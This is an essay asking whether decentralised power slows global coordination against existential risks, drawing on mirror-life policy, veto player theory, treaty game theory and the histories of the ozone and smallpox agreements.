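# Does decentralised power slow the global coordination needed to reduce existential risk?

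## The objection, its premises and its terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Reducing some of these risks appears to require rules that nearly everyone follows, but nobody can currently impose such rules on the whole world. Nearly two hundred states share the power to act, and inside many of them a legislature, a court or an executive can block the others. This power is decentralised, meaning that many actors hold it and none can command the rest. Critics argue that decentralisation delays collective action until it is too late. Defenders reply that the ability to block action also prevents disastrous decisions, and that an authority strong enough to override everyone would itself be an existential risk.

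### One refusal: the case of mirror bacteria

The molecules of living things have a handedness. Natural amino acids are almost all left-handed and natural sugars right-handed, and enzymes and immune systems work by fitting those shapes. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, would consist entirely of molecules with the opposite handedness. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that immune systems, and the viruses that prey on bacteria, might fail to recognise such organisms, which could then infect people, animals and crops and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Most existing antibiotics would not work. New drugs for humans are conceivable, but it would probably be impossible to protect every species at risk. In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries urged that nobody create mirror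 organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research institute RAND, that the technology could arrive in ten to 30 years.

If every state but one forbids the work, laboratories in the remaining state can carry on, and researchers from elsewhere can go there to do it. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) argue in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that pledges by funders likewise achieve little if researchers can find another funder. A bacterium that escaped from the permissive country would not stop at its border. "Everyone needs to agree on how to proceed," Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist and co-author of the 2024 warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

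Partial compliance works better for many other global problems. If nine-tenths of the world's polluters cut their emissions, the world gets most of the benefit. With a self-replicating organism, nine-tenths compliance may only delay its creation, and the length of the delay depends on who makes up the last tenth. A state without advanced synthetic biology can refuse to comply today without adding much risk. That may change, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that falling costs would widen the range of actors able to try to create one.

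The United States Government (2026) has taken a step towards a binding rule. Its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. But the government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all American entities would require further legislation, and it can only encourage other countries to stop. As of September 2026 no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American policy.

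### What both sides are counting

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons adopt a version of this definition and point out that it also covers a system of universal oppression from which humanity could never recover. People would still be alive under such a system, but they and their descendants would have lost the better futures once open to them. Ordinary tyrannies, however murderous, have ended because a foreign army won, the subjects revolted, or the ruler died and the successors quarrelled. A tyranny becomes an existential catastrophe only when it can no longer end in any such way, a condition known as lock-in.

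Counting permanent tyranny as an existential risk alongside extinction puts both sides' concerns on one scale, so neither side can win by claiming that survival matters more than freedom, or the reverse. If, to use invented numbers, a world authority lowered this century's chance of an engineered catastrophe by two percentage points but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by three, it would have increased existential risk. Someone who cared only about existential risk would then have to oppose the authority, but would have to support it if the numbers were reversed.

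Nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe and then measure which political system handled it best, so Porter and Gibbons use indirect evidence about how well a system produces informed, rational and far-sighted decisions. On that evidence they doubt that democracy always does best, though they say they do not know what would do better. Their complaint is that voters are often ignorant, irrational and short-sighted. This is separate from the complaint about decentralised power, which would still apply to a world of two hundred dictatorships because no one would govern them all.

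### Two divisions of power and three kinds of power

The American policy ran into two limits. Congress has to agree before the ban can reach everyone in the United States, because of checks and balances, the rules that let institutions within a state block, review or reverse one another's decisions. Other countries can ignore the ban altogether, because power is also decentralised between states.

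Power can be divided between countries without being divided within them, and vice versa. An autocrat may close every laboratory in the country by decree and still have no say over laboratories across the border, while a world government might be restrained by its own courts and legislature. An argument for overriding national vetoes on dangerous research therefore does not, by itself, support weakening domestic courts. A president free of all domestic checks could perhaps ratify a treaty sooner, but could not make other countries sign it.

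"Decentralised" also conflates three powers that an actor may hold. The first is the power to act alone. A laboratory that builds a mirror bacterium needs no consent from others, though everyone bears the risk. The second is the power to block. If a state rejects a draft treaty at a conference run by consensus, no one gets a treaty. Actors with this power are called veto players, and veto player theory is about how their number and disagreements affect the chance of change. The third is the power to stay outside. A state may decline to join a treaty that others conclude, which leaves them with a rule that doesn't bind every state. The absent state may be a hold-out, which wants better terms or wants to avoid a burden, or a free rider, which benefits from the treaty's protection without contributing to it.

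A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others untouched. If the conference switched from consensus to majority voting, no single state could block the text, but any state could still decline to join, since treaties generally bind only the states that consent to them. Trade penalties for non-members would make staying out expensive, but they would not help a conference that cannot agree on a text.

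Veto power can even protect people from someone acting alone. If a mirror-life experiment needed the approval of five bodies, any one of them could prevent it. Whether vetoes add to safety depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens when nobody reaches a collective decision. Vetoes protect the public if the law forbids an experiment until it is approved, but if the law permits it until it is banned, a veto can block the ban and let the experimenter go ahead.

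### Coordination speed

Coordination speed here means the time from recognising a danger to enforcing a measure against it, so a smaller figure is better. The figure depends on how both dates are chosen. Scientists have discussed the benefits and risks of mirror organisms for more than thirty years, according to Zhu (2025) in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*. Yet nobody carried out a thorough risk assessment until the one behind the 2024 warning. The United States took nineteen months to announce a ban on federal funding, counting from December 2024, or over three decades counting from the first published worries. The later date seems fairer, because a government can hardly be late in responding to a danger that the relevant experts have not yet assessed.

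The end of a coordination delay is easier to misdate than its start. Coordination is complete only when somebody checks compliance and penalises violators, so even a signed treaty is not enough. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life, and that participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed an entreaty against creating it. It also records one biosecurity expert's disappointment that no immediate moratorium followed. Neither text meets the standard for complete coordination, so the delay continues for the world as a whole.

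Whether coordination is too slow depends on how soon the danger arrives. Taking eight years to get from warning to enforcement would be fast enough for mirror bacteria if the estimate that they are ten years away holds, but too slow for a pandemic that spreads worldwide in weeks. But Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria sooner.

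### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the objection to decentralised power runs as follows.

1. Some existential risks can be reduced enough only by measures that bind nearly every relevant actor.
2. Decentralised power lets many actors refuse or delay such measures.
3. The delay often exceeds the time available.
4. A more concentrated authority would adopt the right measure sooner.
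5. The existential risk this removes exceeds the existential risk that concentration adds.

Therefore, a more concentrated authority would leave humanity with less existential risk overall.

The argument depends on premise 1, because a refusal elsewhere would hardly matter if a few capable states could reduce a risk far enough between them, or if each country could defend itself. Mirror bacteria are a strong candidate for the premise because defences against them look so poor. More generally, Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some technologies could devastate civilisation by default unless governance changes drastically. Because premise 1 is only about "some" cases, a single true case would satisfy it, but would support an authority over that one technology and nothing wider. According to an article in Think Global Health, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently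 motivated bad actor once the method for making mirror bacteria is feasible. If so, even a law binding every state might come too late unless it kept the method from maturing.

Premise 2 can fail when actors are able to refuse but do not want to. This makes mirror life a weaker example for critics of decentralisation than it might seem. Unlike nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage, mirror bacteria promise little that chemists cannot get by other means. Cuéllar and colleagues report that several scientists who once pursued mirror bacteria now oppose their creation. BBC Science Focus notes that the European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but that no group is known to be trying to make mirror organisms today.

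Scientists disagree about where to draw the line. Ting Zhu's laboratory in Hangzhou has been trying since 2016 to synthesise a highly simplified mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. Some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome. Zhu replies that the simplified version could make only short peptides and small proteins, that it would probably speed up drug discovery, and that limits on basic research are premature. Zhu proposes a later checkpoint, when somebody first assembles a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from biological parts, and also backs a voluntary commitment to prevent dangerous organisms of either handedness. So people who share a goal can still delay a rule for years because they disagree about its wording.

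If premise 3 is false, decentralised power slows coordination, but not by enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The delay may still lead to deaths and financial losses, which are serious reasons to want faster institutions. Premise 3 is also the most clearly empirical of the five because it compares two durations, though at least one of them is a forecast for any danger that has not yet arrived.

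Premise 4 contains two claims, that the authority would act sooner and that it would choose the right measure. The American policy shows how the first could be true and the second false. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports microbiologists' objections that the policy's broad categories will impede the country's response to infectious disease, and that money for safer facilities would do more good than prohibition. Their complaint concerns research on dangerous pathogens in general, not mirror organisms, and they may be wrong. But if a world authority made such a mistake, no country outside its control could do the research it had banned.

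Premise 5 is where I would expect most of the argument's opponents to make their stand, though they need not concede the other four.

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, the conclusion fails if concentrating power adds more risk than it removes. The added risk could come from permanent tyranny, errors that nobody can veto, or the violence of setting up the authority. The comparison is also only between concentrated power and the present arrangement, and a third might be safer than either.

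### Older forms of the dispute

Both sides take much of their vocabulary from Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, though neither man was arguing about extinction or world government. In the *Federalist* papers of 1787–88, written to win support for the new American constitution, Hamilton defended "energy in the executive". He argued in the seventieth paper that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than any group, while a divided executive quarrels in emergencies and lets each member blame the rest. Madison, in the forty-seventh, called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". The fifty-first paper describes a double safeguard in which the people divide power between the states and the federal government, then divide each government's share among separate departments.

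The two men were allies, and it is easy to exaggerate the contrast between them. Hamilton welcomed slowness in a legislature, where quarrels encourage deliberation and restrain the majority. But he thought delay lost its value once lawmakers had made a decision and someone had to carry it out. This distinction matters for premise 4 because an institution can be slow to choose a measure and quick to enforce it.

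Immanuel Kant applied the question to the whole world in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), whose second definitive article founds the law of nations on a federation of free states. He preferred separate states, even with the danger of war between them, to their fusion under one power that outgrows the others and becomes a universal monarchy. In the passage quoted in *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state*, he says that laws lose their force as the range of government expands, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good and finally decays into anarchy. Retellings often omit the decay into anarchy, but it shows that Kant expected the universal monarchy to fail at keeping order as well as at respecting freedom, which would count against premise 4 as much as premise 5. His warning may not apply to every kind of world state. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) discusses it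 as a danger of a state of states established by coercion, which leaves room for one that its members join freely.

Craig (2008) recounts in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* that after the atomic bomb was used in 1945, Albert Einstein, the university president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson called for an immediate world state because they believed nothing else could prevent a third world war. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, would have denied the great powers a veto over punishing violators. It failed in late 1946, and by the 1950s serious talk of world government had largely ended. Around 1960 Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two American thinkers known for their scepticism about idealistic schemes, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could say how to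 persuade Washington and Moscow to accept one. On Craig's account, Bertrand Russell once proposed waging war on the Soviet Union to bring one about, which shows that creating a central authority can involve the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

Interest in world government revived after the Cold War, and the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is among those who have since defended the idea. As Craig describes it, Kant's fear was close to the modern idea of lock-in, because under a single world state rebels would have no foreign support and refugees would have no other country to flee to. Craig offers two replies. First, Kant wrote before war could kill everyone, so the alternative to a world state is now more dangerous. Second, a world government would have no foreign enemies. The political theorist Daniel Deudney thinks it could therefore remain small and federal, since rulers have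 often used outside threats to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent. The first reply is sound, but it does not reduce the danger of tyranny. The second is weaker for the risks at issue here, because rulers also justify repression by pointing to enemies within, and a government charged with finding hidden laboratories would have such enemies from the start.

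## How vetoes and hold-outs delay collective decisions

A fairly exact theory supports Premise 2, that decentralised power lets many actors refuse or delay. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis compared political systems solely by their capacity to change policy, which depends on their veto players, the actors who must agree to a change. The Greek parliament can change Greek law by itself. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president (Tsebelis, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, 2000).

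The theory covers the power to block a decision but not the power to stay outside a treaty. Premise 1 depends on how much a state's absence matters, which varies with the danger.

### What every veto player will accept

Suppose several governments are negotiating rules for dangerous laboratory work, and any of them can veto a change. A scale from 0 to 100 measures how strict the rules are, and the present rules stand at 20. Each government has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies nearer to it. A government with an ideal of 60 is 40 points away from the present rules, so it prefers anything between 20 and 100 to them. In general, a government with ideal *x* prefers everything between 20 and 2*x* − 20. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that all veto players prefer to the present rules the winset, and it shrinks as governments join.

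| Ideal of the joining government | Rules it prefers to 20 | Rules that all members so far prefer to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 to 100 | 20 to 100 |
| 40 | 20 to 60 | 20 to 60 |
| 22 | 20 to 24 | 20 to 24 |
| 15 | 10 to 20 | none |

The last row is gridlock, where no change can win the consent of everyone who must agree. But most of the damage comes before gridlock. If the government at 60 drafts the text and the others can only take it or leave it, it can get rules of almost 60 when its only partner is the government at 40. Once the government at 22 also has a veto, the drafter can get no more than 24. Vetoes therefore weaken treaties as well as block them, and anyone who looks only for failed treaties will miss much of their effect. A weak rule against an existential danger may be worth little more than no rule.

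The number of veto players matters less than how far apart their preferences are. If governments with ideal policies at 22 and 60 on a scale already hold vetoes, giving another to a government at 40 changes nothing. That government would prefer the status quo to a proposal only if its ideal lay on the status quo's side of the midpoint between the status quo and the proposal. At least one of the outer governments would then be on that side too, and would veto the proposal anyway. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed" and proves that the result holds for any number of policy dimensions. A conference of 193 states with ideals between 22 and 60 would be no more prone to gridlock than a meeting of the two at the ends, but adding one state at 15 would make gridlock more likely.

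In this theory, gridlock can also end without any government losing its veto. If alarming new evidence moved every government's ideal up by ten points, the most reluctant government's ideal would rise from 15 to 25, and rules between 20 and 30 would become possible.

Changing the voting rule is the more familiar remedy. Tsebelis's example is the European Union, whose Council of Ministers in practice decided by unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The new rule may not explain all of this, because governments willing to give up their vetoes for a single market presumably wanted one already. Majority rule also can't take a group further than the deciding voter is willing to go. In the laboratory example, a three-quarters rule would let the others override the government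 at 15, but they would then need the vote of the government at 22, and the rules would still stop at 24.

### Refusing a deal that one prefers

Real negotiators often reject small improvements, although we have assumed so far that each government accepts any improvement. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that an opposition party may lose votes by helping the government to get things done, so it may reject a reform that it prefers to the status quo. Ganghof measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", the greatest distance from its ideal that an actor will tolerate divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo. The ratio is always one in Tsebelis's theory, where actors accept any improvement on the status quo.

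If the government at 40 has a ratio of 0.6, it will reject anything more than 12 points from its ideal, so it will accept only rules from 28 to 52. This helps it when it bargains with the government at 60 alone, because the drafter must now offer 52 instead of almost 60. But the government at 22 still accepts nothing above 24, so the three cannot agree on any rule, although all of them prefer 23 to the present 20. This seems closer than the simple model to what people mean when they complain of gridlock over a shared danger.

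Hold-outs can also ask for money or time. The review *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026) reports that German unions obtained 40 billion euros and a timetable running to 2038 in return for accepting the end of coal. Britain phased out coal quickly after 2015 because the industry had few institutional channels for obstructing the change. Compensation can turn opponents into supporters, but it also gives incumbents who know it is on offer a reason to threaten opposition.

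### How consent compounds

A simple calculation makes unanimity look hopeless in large groups. If each of *n* actors agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is *p* to the power *n*. If *p* is 95%, this chance is 60% for 10 actors, 8% for 50, and 0.005% for 193, the number of United Nations member states. Each of the 193 states would have to be 99.6% likely to agree for there to be an even chance of unanimity.

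The same arithmetic gives a crude estimate of delay. If the actors tried again every year and each made a fresh decision, ten actors would take less than two years on average to agree, and 50 would take 13. For 193 actors the average would be about 20,000 years, which is unrealistic because conferences of nearly 200 states do sometimes adopt texts by consensus.

Treating the states' answers as independent is a mistake, because governments read the same scientific reports, follow allies, and rewrite drafts to meet one another's objections. Repeated attempts are not independent either, since a state that refused last year for a reason that still holds will probably refuse again. If the 193 states voted as ten independent blocs, each with a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity would rise to about 60%. If they all voted together, it would be 95%.

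There is some evidence that countries' decisions depend on one another. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) examined the climate laws of 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024. A country was more likely to pass a climate law when other countries had passed more of them in the previous year, even after allowing for its own long-term trend. A doubling of the other countries' laws was associated with a rise of about 19 percentage points in that likelihood. These are correlations, and a common cause, such as cheaper solar panels, may explain them, but either way the countries were not deciding independently.

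Even when states' decisions depend on each other, the chance that all of them agree can't exceed the chance that the least willing one does. If 192 governments are certain to consent and one is 10% likely to, unanimity has a 10% chance. This agrees with the veto player model, in which a single government at 15 did more harm than any number of governments in the middle. I think critics of decentralised power who cite the number of states are therefore using the wrong measure.

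### Treaties that states can decline to join

A state without the power to block can still free ride. Suppose 100 identical countries can each pay 10 to reduce a danger by an amount worth 1 to every country, including itself. A country acting alone pays 10 to gain 1. If all act, each receives 100 and pays 10, a net gain of 90. But a country that stays out while the other 99 act gains 99. Each country is better off by 9 if it does nothing, whatever the others do.

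Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines what treaties can achieve under these conditions when no third party can enforce them. Such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving. In the invented case, it would have 11 members, each receiving 11 and paying 10. If one left, the other ten would only break even and would have no reason to continue, so the leaver would lose its net gain of 1. A twelfth country would net 2 by joining but gets 11 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at 11 members and gains the world 990 in total, out of a possible 9,000.

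Barrett's two models are more elaborate, but in both, treaties can achieve little more than countries would without cooperating when many share the resource. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), Barrett found that three countries can be too many for some problems while 200 is a small number for others, and that fewer countries can sustain full cooperation as the total gains from cooperating rise. The invented example follows the same pattern. If the cost of acting rises from 10 to 99.5, the effort is worthwhile only when all 100 countries join, so any country that leaves ends it. All 100 then take part, but each gains only half a unit.

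A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has changed anything. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. A text on environmental treaties from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization raises the possibility that such agreements only record what states would have done anyway.

Penalties for leaving could change these results, but only if states are willing to carry them out. One of the FAO text's conditions for a self-enforcing treaty is that members must not prefer to renegotiate once somebody has cheated. When the only penalty is to reduce one's own effort, it harms those who impose it. This problem looks especially serious for existential risks. A state that stopped policing its own mirror-life laboratories to punish a defector would endanger itself, and the defector would know that it was unlikely to do so.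 Trade sanctions are more believable because imposing them doesn't recreate the danger.

Melnick's figures are evidence against the simplest version of this theory, which implies that countries do less when others do more. Melnick's explanation is that one country's climate laws affect others in two ways. They reduce the need for further emissions cuts, which encourages free riding, but they also suggest that green investment is profitable, which encourages imitation. The encouragement to imitate may be weak for a ban on dangerous research, since abstaining produces no profits for others to notice.

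### Which common goods need everyone

In the example of the 100 countries, protection depends on their total effort, as it does with cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The other countries can make up for one refusal by doing more, so universal consent would be useful but isn't necessary.

For other common goods, the level of protection equals the effort of the weakest contributor. Keeping mirror bacteria out of the world is the clearest example. These goods need the consent, or at least the compliance, of every actor capable of causing the harm. At the other extreme, some goods depend on the single best effort. If one space agency deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, even if every other agency failed or never tried. Decentralised power may help here because several actors can try without waiting for permission, although each may also hope that another will pay.

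Premise 1 is thus most plausible for weakest-link goods. But free riding, the usual explanation for why states refuse to comply, mostly disappears for these goods. Suppose each of the 100 countries still pays 10 to comply, but each now receives 100 if all comply and nothing if even one refuses. A country that expects the other 99 to comply gains 90 by joining them and nothing by refusing, because its refusal would destroy the benefit.

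Distrust and holding out remain obstacles. Complying is worthwhile for a government only if the chance that all the others will comply is above 10%. If it judges the others separately and treats their decisions as independent, it needs to be almost 98% confident in each of them. The compounding of consent therefore returns as doubt about whether one's own sacrifice will be wasted. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated is harder to win over. If it values the protection at 5, it needs a payment of at least 5 before it will comply, and it can demand far more because each of the others loses 90 if it refuses.

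Critics who use climate change as their model of failed global coordination therefore treat two problems as one. Countries have strong incentives to free ride on others' emissions cuts, but those cuts help even if some countries don't take part. Preventing the creation of mirror bacteria requires nearly every country to comply, though a government that believes the warnings has little reason to defect. The objection to decentralised power is strongest where preventing a danger requires universal compliance and anyone who breaks the rule stands to gain.

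### Two kinds of race

A race to develop a dangerous technology may offer such a reward. Game theorists distinguish two situations that can look the same from outside. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one of two rival states, with 4 as the best.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

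In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so two rational states race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because a state certain that its rival will hold back still gains by racing. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each state wants to hold back if the other does. If the payoffs are amounts and not just rankings, a state will hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Both may still race, but only because each fears that the other will.

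Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed rivalry between armed states as both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. Dasdan proves that universal racing is the only equilibrium of a single round when racing is always better for the individual and everyone would gain from universal restraint. Dasdan also argues that the development of advanced artificial intelligence has this structure if those conditions hold, which the proof cannot establish. A developer that expects to control the new system and pull ahead of its rivals is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that expects a rushed system to kill everyone, including its makers, is in an assurance game. Two rivals might disagree about which outcome to expect, and reassuring the fearful one would then not restrain the confident one.

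How much authority a solution needs depends on whether the problem is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, reliable inspection may be enough, since each side only has to see that the other has stopped. A prisoner's dilemma requires penalties or rewards large enough to change the pay-offs, unless the parties expect to deal with each other for long enough that the prospect of retaliation deters cheating. Mirror bacteria look more like an assurance game because they offer little strategic advantage. Nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a large advantage, had at least some features of a prisoner's dilemma.

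### Vetoes and climate laws

Nathan Madden tested veto player theory on climate policy in a doctoral dissertation, *It's Not Easy Being Green* (2013), and then in a 2014 article covering 23 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 1996 and 2010. Madden scored each state on institutions that might obstruct legislation, including federalism, a strong second chamber, a presidency, referendums and courts able to overturn laws. The dissertation reports that states with more of these institutions adopted fewer climate policies overall and fewer major ones. More policy activity was associated with lower emissions, so this evidence suggests that vetoes somewhat weaken climate protection. Madden also expected vetoes to reduce the number of policies that concentrate costs on heavy emitters, who have the most reason to use a veto, but the dissertation's summary of findings does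 not include that result.

The study gives qualified support to premise 2. Political institutions hardly change in fifteen years, so the comparison is mainly between countries that differ in many other ways. Madden used a statistical technique meant for slow-moving variables, and the effect of veto players is only weakly significant without one of the terms it adds. The study also counts policies adopted rather than measuring the time from a warning to a law. It concerns checks and balances within states, so it cannot show how much faster the world would act if states lost their vetoes over one another.

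The score also may not measure vetoes in Tsebelis's sense. Madden gives the highest mark for electoral system to countries with single-member districts. But in Britain such elections usually put one party in charge, and Tsebelis counts British-style systems as having a single veto player.

Ganghof warned about difficulties like this a decade earlier. Researchers have to decide who really holds a veto, work out what those actors want, and judge whether one veto is equivalent to another. They often infer an actor's preferences from the behaviour they are trying to explain, which makes it too easy to find a veto behind every failure. Tsebelis's own study of labour laws in Europe found that the most ideologically divided governments passed about one law fewer than single-party governments. Ganghof notes that this result depends heavily on four unusual governments and is not statistically significant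 without them.

After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other countries felt pressure to follow, and an earlier study concluded that those with more veto players cut less. Ganghof argues in reply that the shock had changed what politicians believed. Left-wing governments that disliked tax cuts for the rich made them anyway, and the number of vetoes no longer mattered much where beliefs converged. A frightening enough discovery about an existential risk might also make vetoes matter less, but only if it frightens the people who hold them.

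Still, like Madden, Jahn found in *The Agenda Setting Power Model in Comparative Politics* that veto players hinder governments in getting the environmental policies they prefer. The study covered environmental performance in 21 industrialised democracies from 1980 to 2012. It would be surprising if vetoes had no such effect, but the size of the effect is poorly known.

### When more vetoes help

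Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, object that the standard theory considers only one decision at a time. In their first model, three parties make policy over two periods, and the constitution gives either two or all three of them a veto in each period. Those with vetoes in the first period can agree on a policy that nobody can change in the second. When only two parties hold vetoes, each party has a one-in-three chance of having none in the second period. It may therefore prefer a fixed policy to one its rivals could rewrite, even though a fixed policy cannot be adjusted after a shock. When all three hold vetoes, no party risks exclusion, so they leave the policy open to change, and the system with more vetoes adapts better.

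In the second model by Tommasi and colleagues, parties repeatedly divide a budget. In each round, everyone benefits if the money goes to whichever sector a shock has hit. The party that drafts the budget could take the money for itself, but it would have to buy the consent of every other veto player. The more veto players there are, the smaller the share it would keep, and the less tempted it is to sacrifice future cooperation. Tommasi and colleagues also compared actual countries and found no negative correlation between the number of veto players and the ability to adapt policy.

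This is a good argument against the claim that vetoes necessarily cause delay, but it applies less well to the whole world. In the second model, cooperation becomes easier with more veto players but harder with more parties in total, and a global conference has many of both. The mechanism also depends on the parties being able to punish bad behaviour later. States that trade with and borrow from one another can do this while a danger develops slowly, but not if a refusal leads to extinction.

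Vetoes can also improve what governments propose. Most versions of the theory take the possible policies as given. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2023) instead assumes that somebody has to work to raise a proposal's quality, meaning features that all sides value, such as lower costs or competent administration. An actor's satisfaction equals the policy's quality minus the square of its distance from the actor's ideal. On the scale used earlier, the government at 15 is 5 points from the status quo, a loss of 25. It would lose 36 under a rule at 21, so it would accept that rule if the drafters added at least 11 units of quality, perhaps through cheaper inspections or clear exemptions for harmless research. It would need at least 200 units to accept a rule at 30.

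Whether drafters put effort into a proposal depends on how extreme the veto players are. Hirsch and Shotts find that somewhat extreme veto players can benefit centrists, because a side that dislikes the status quo needs a moderate, well-made proposal to get past them. When veto players are very extreme, the effort is no longer worthwhile and gridlock follows. In the symmetrical version of the model, complete gridlock becomes possible once the veto players' distance from the centre reaches the drafters' distance divided by *α* − 1, where *α* is the cost of a unit of quality. If *α* is 3, that point is halfway from the centre to the drafters, and if *α* is 5, it is a quarter of the way. Hirsch and Shotts built the model with legislatures in mind, especially the United States Senate, where most important bills need 60 votes out of 100. It does not include the time that better drafting takes,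 which might be the main drawback when a danger is moving fast.

Vetoes can delay a rule, but they can also make it harder to reverse once it is adopted. Campos and colleagues describe how Germany kept supporting renewable energy even though it cost consumers 7 billion euros a year, while Britain reversed its subsidies when they cost about £1 billion. When the German government tried to cut payments to renewable producers in 2012, the upper house vetoed the cuts. The review also cites a study of fuel taxes after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Countries with proportional representation, which tends to produce coalitions and so more veto players, kept their taxes high if they also had strong welfare states. Countries with majoritarian elections let theirs fall by 20 to 40% in real terms over the following decade. The protection failed, however, where trade unions opposed the taxes.

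## How long global agreements on grave dangers have taken

The table dates seven of the many attempts governments have made since 1945 to reach agreements on shared dangers. These attempts are a partial test of premise 3, the claim that the delay often exceeds the time available. The dates of recognition are the least certain. Each marks an early warning or proposal that governments could have acted on, and moving one by a decade would change the interval considerably.

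| Attempt | Danger recognised | Agreed | In force | Who could block | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Montreal Protocol) | 1974 | 1987 | 1989 | A few large producers and users | Production limits, trade bans |
| Smallpox eradication | Long known; global plan proposed 1958 | 1959 | Full programme from 1967 | Any country with cases | No treaty; last natural case 1977 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 1945 | 1968 | 1970 | The superpowers | Inspections in states without the weapons |
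| Nuclear tests (Comprehensive Test Ban) | 1954 | 1996 | Not yet | Any of 44 named states | Nothing yet, though sensors detect explosions |
| Biological weapons (Biological Weapons Convention) | 1925 | 1972 | 1975 | Any member, at review conferences | No inspections |
| Climate (1992 convention, Paris Agreement) | 1988 | 1992, 2015 | 1994, 2016 | Any determined group of members | Reporting, but not cuts |
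| Pandemics (WHO Pandemic Agreement) | 2020 | 2025 | Not yet | Any determined group of members | Nothing yet |

Based on these dates, the ozone treaty took 15 years to go from warning to legal force, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 25, and the Biological Weapons Convention took 50. Formal negotiations on each text lasted about four years or less. Most of the delay came before governments were willing to negotiate, or after they had a text but would not ratify or enforce it. The ozone treaty is the only clear success among the treaties when measured by checks on compliance and penalties for violators.

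### Ozone and smallpox

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European producers resisted limits, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to little beyond research. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

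The Montreal Protocol's first limits would only have halved CFC use, but its members tightened them within three years. A two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the decision binds members who voted against it. Members have always decided by consensus, perhaps partly because they know they could vote. They also stopped trading the chemicals with non-members, which made staying outside expensive. After scientists detected unexplained CFC emissions in 2018 and traced much of them to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down and the emissions fell.

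Fifteen years was fast enough to prevent the worst damage to the ozone layer. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without controls on ozone-depleting chemicals and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have vanished by 2065. The delay still caused deaths from skin cancer, and the Antarctic hole will probably not close until the 2060s.

Smallpox eradication needed the cooperation of every country where the disease circulated, because an outbreak in one could reinfect the others. No treaty required countries to take part, and no authority could compel them. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958, and the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, adopted it a year later but gave it little money. The Assembly approved a serious budget in 1966, by two votes. The last person to catch the disease naturally was infected in Somalia in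 1977.

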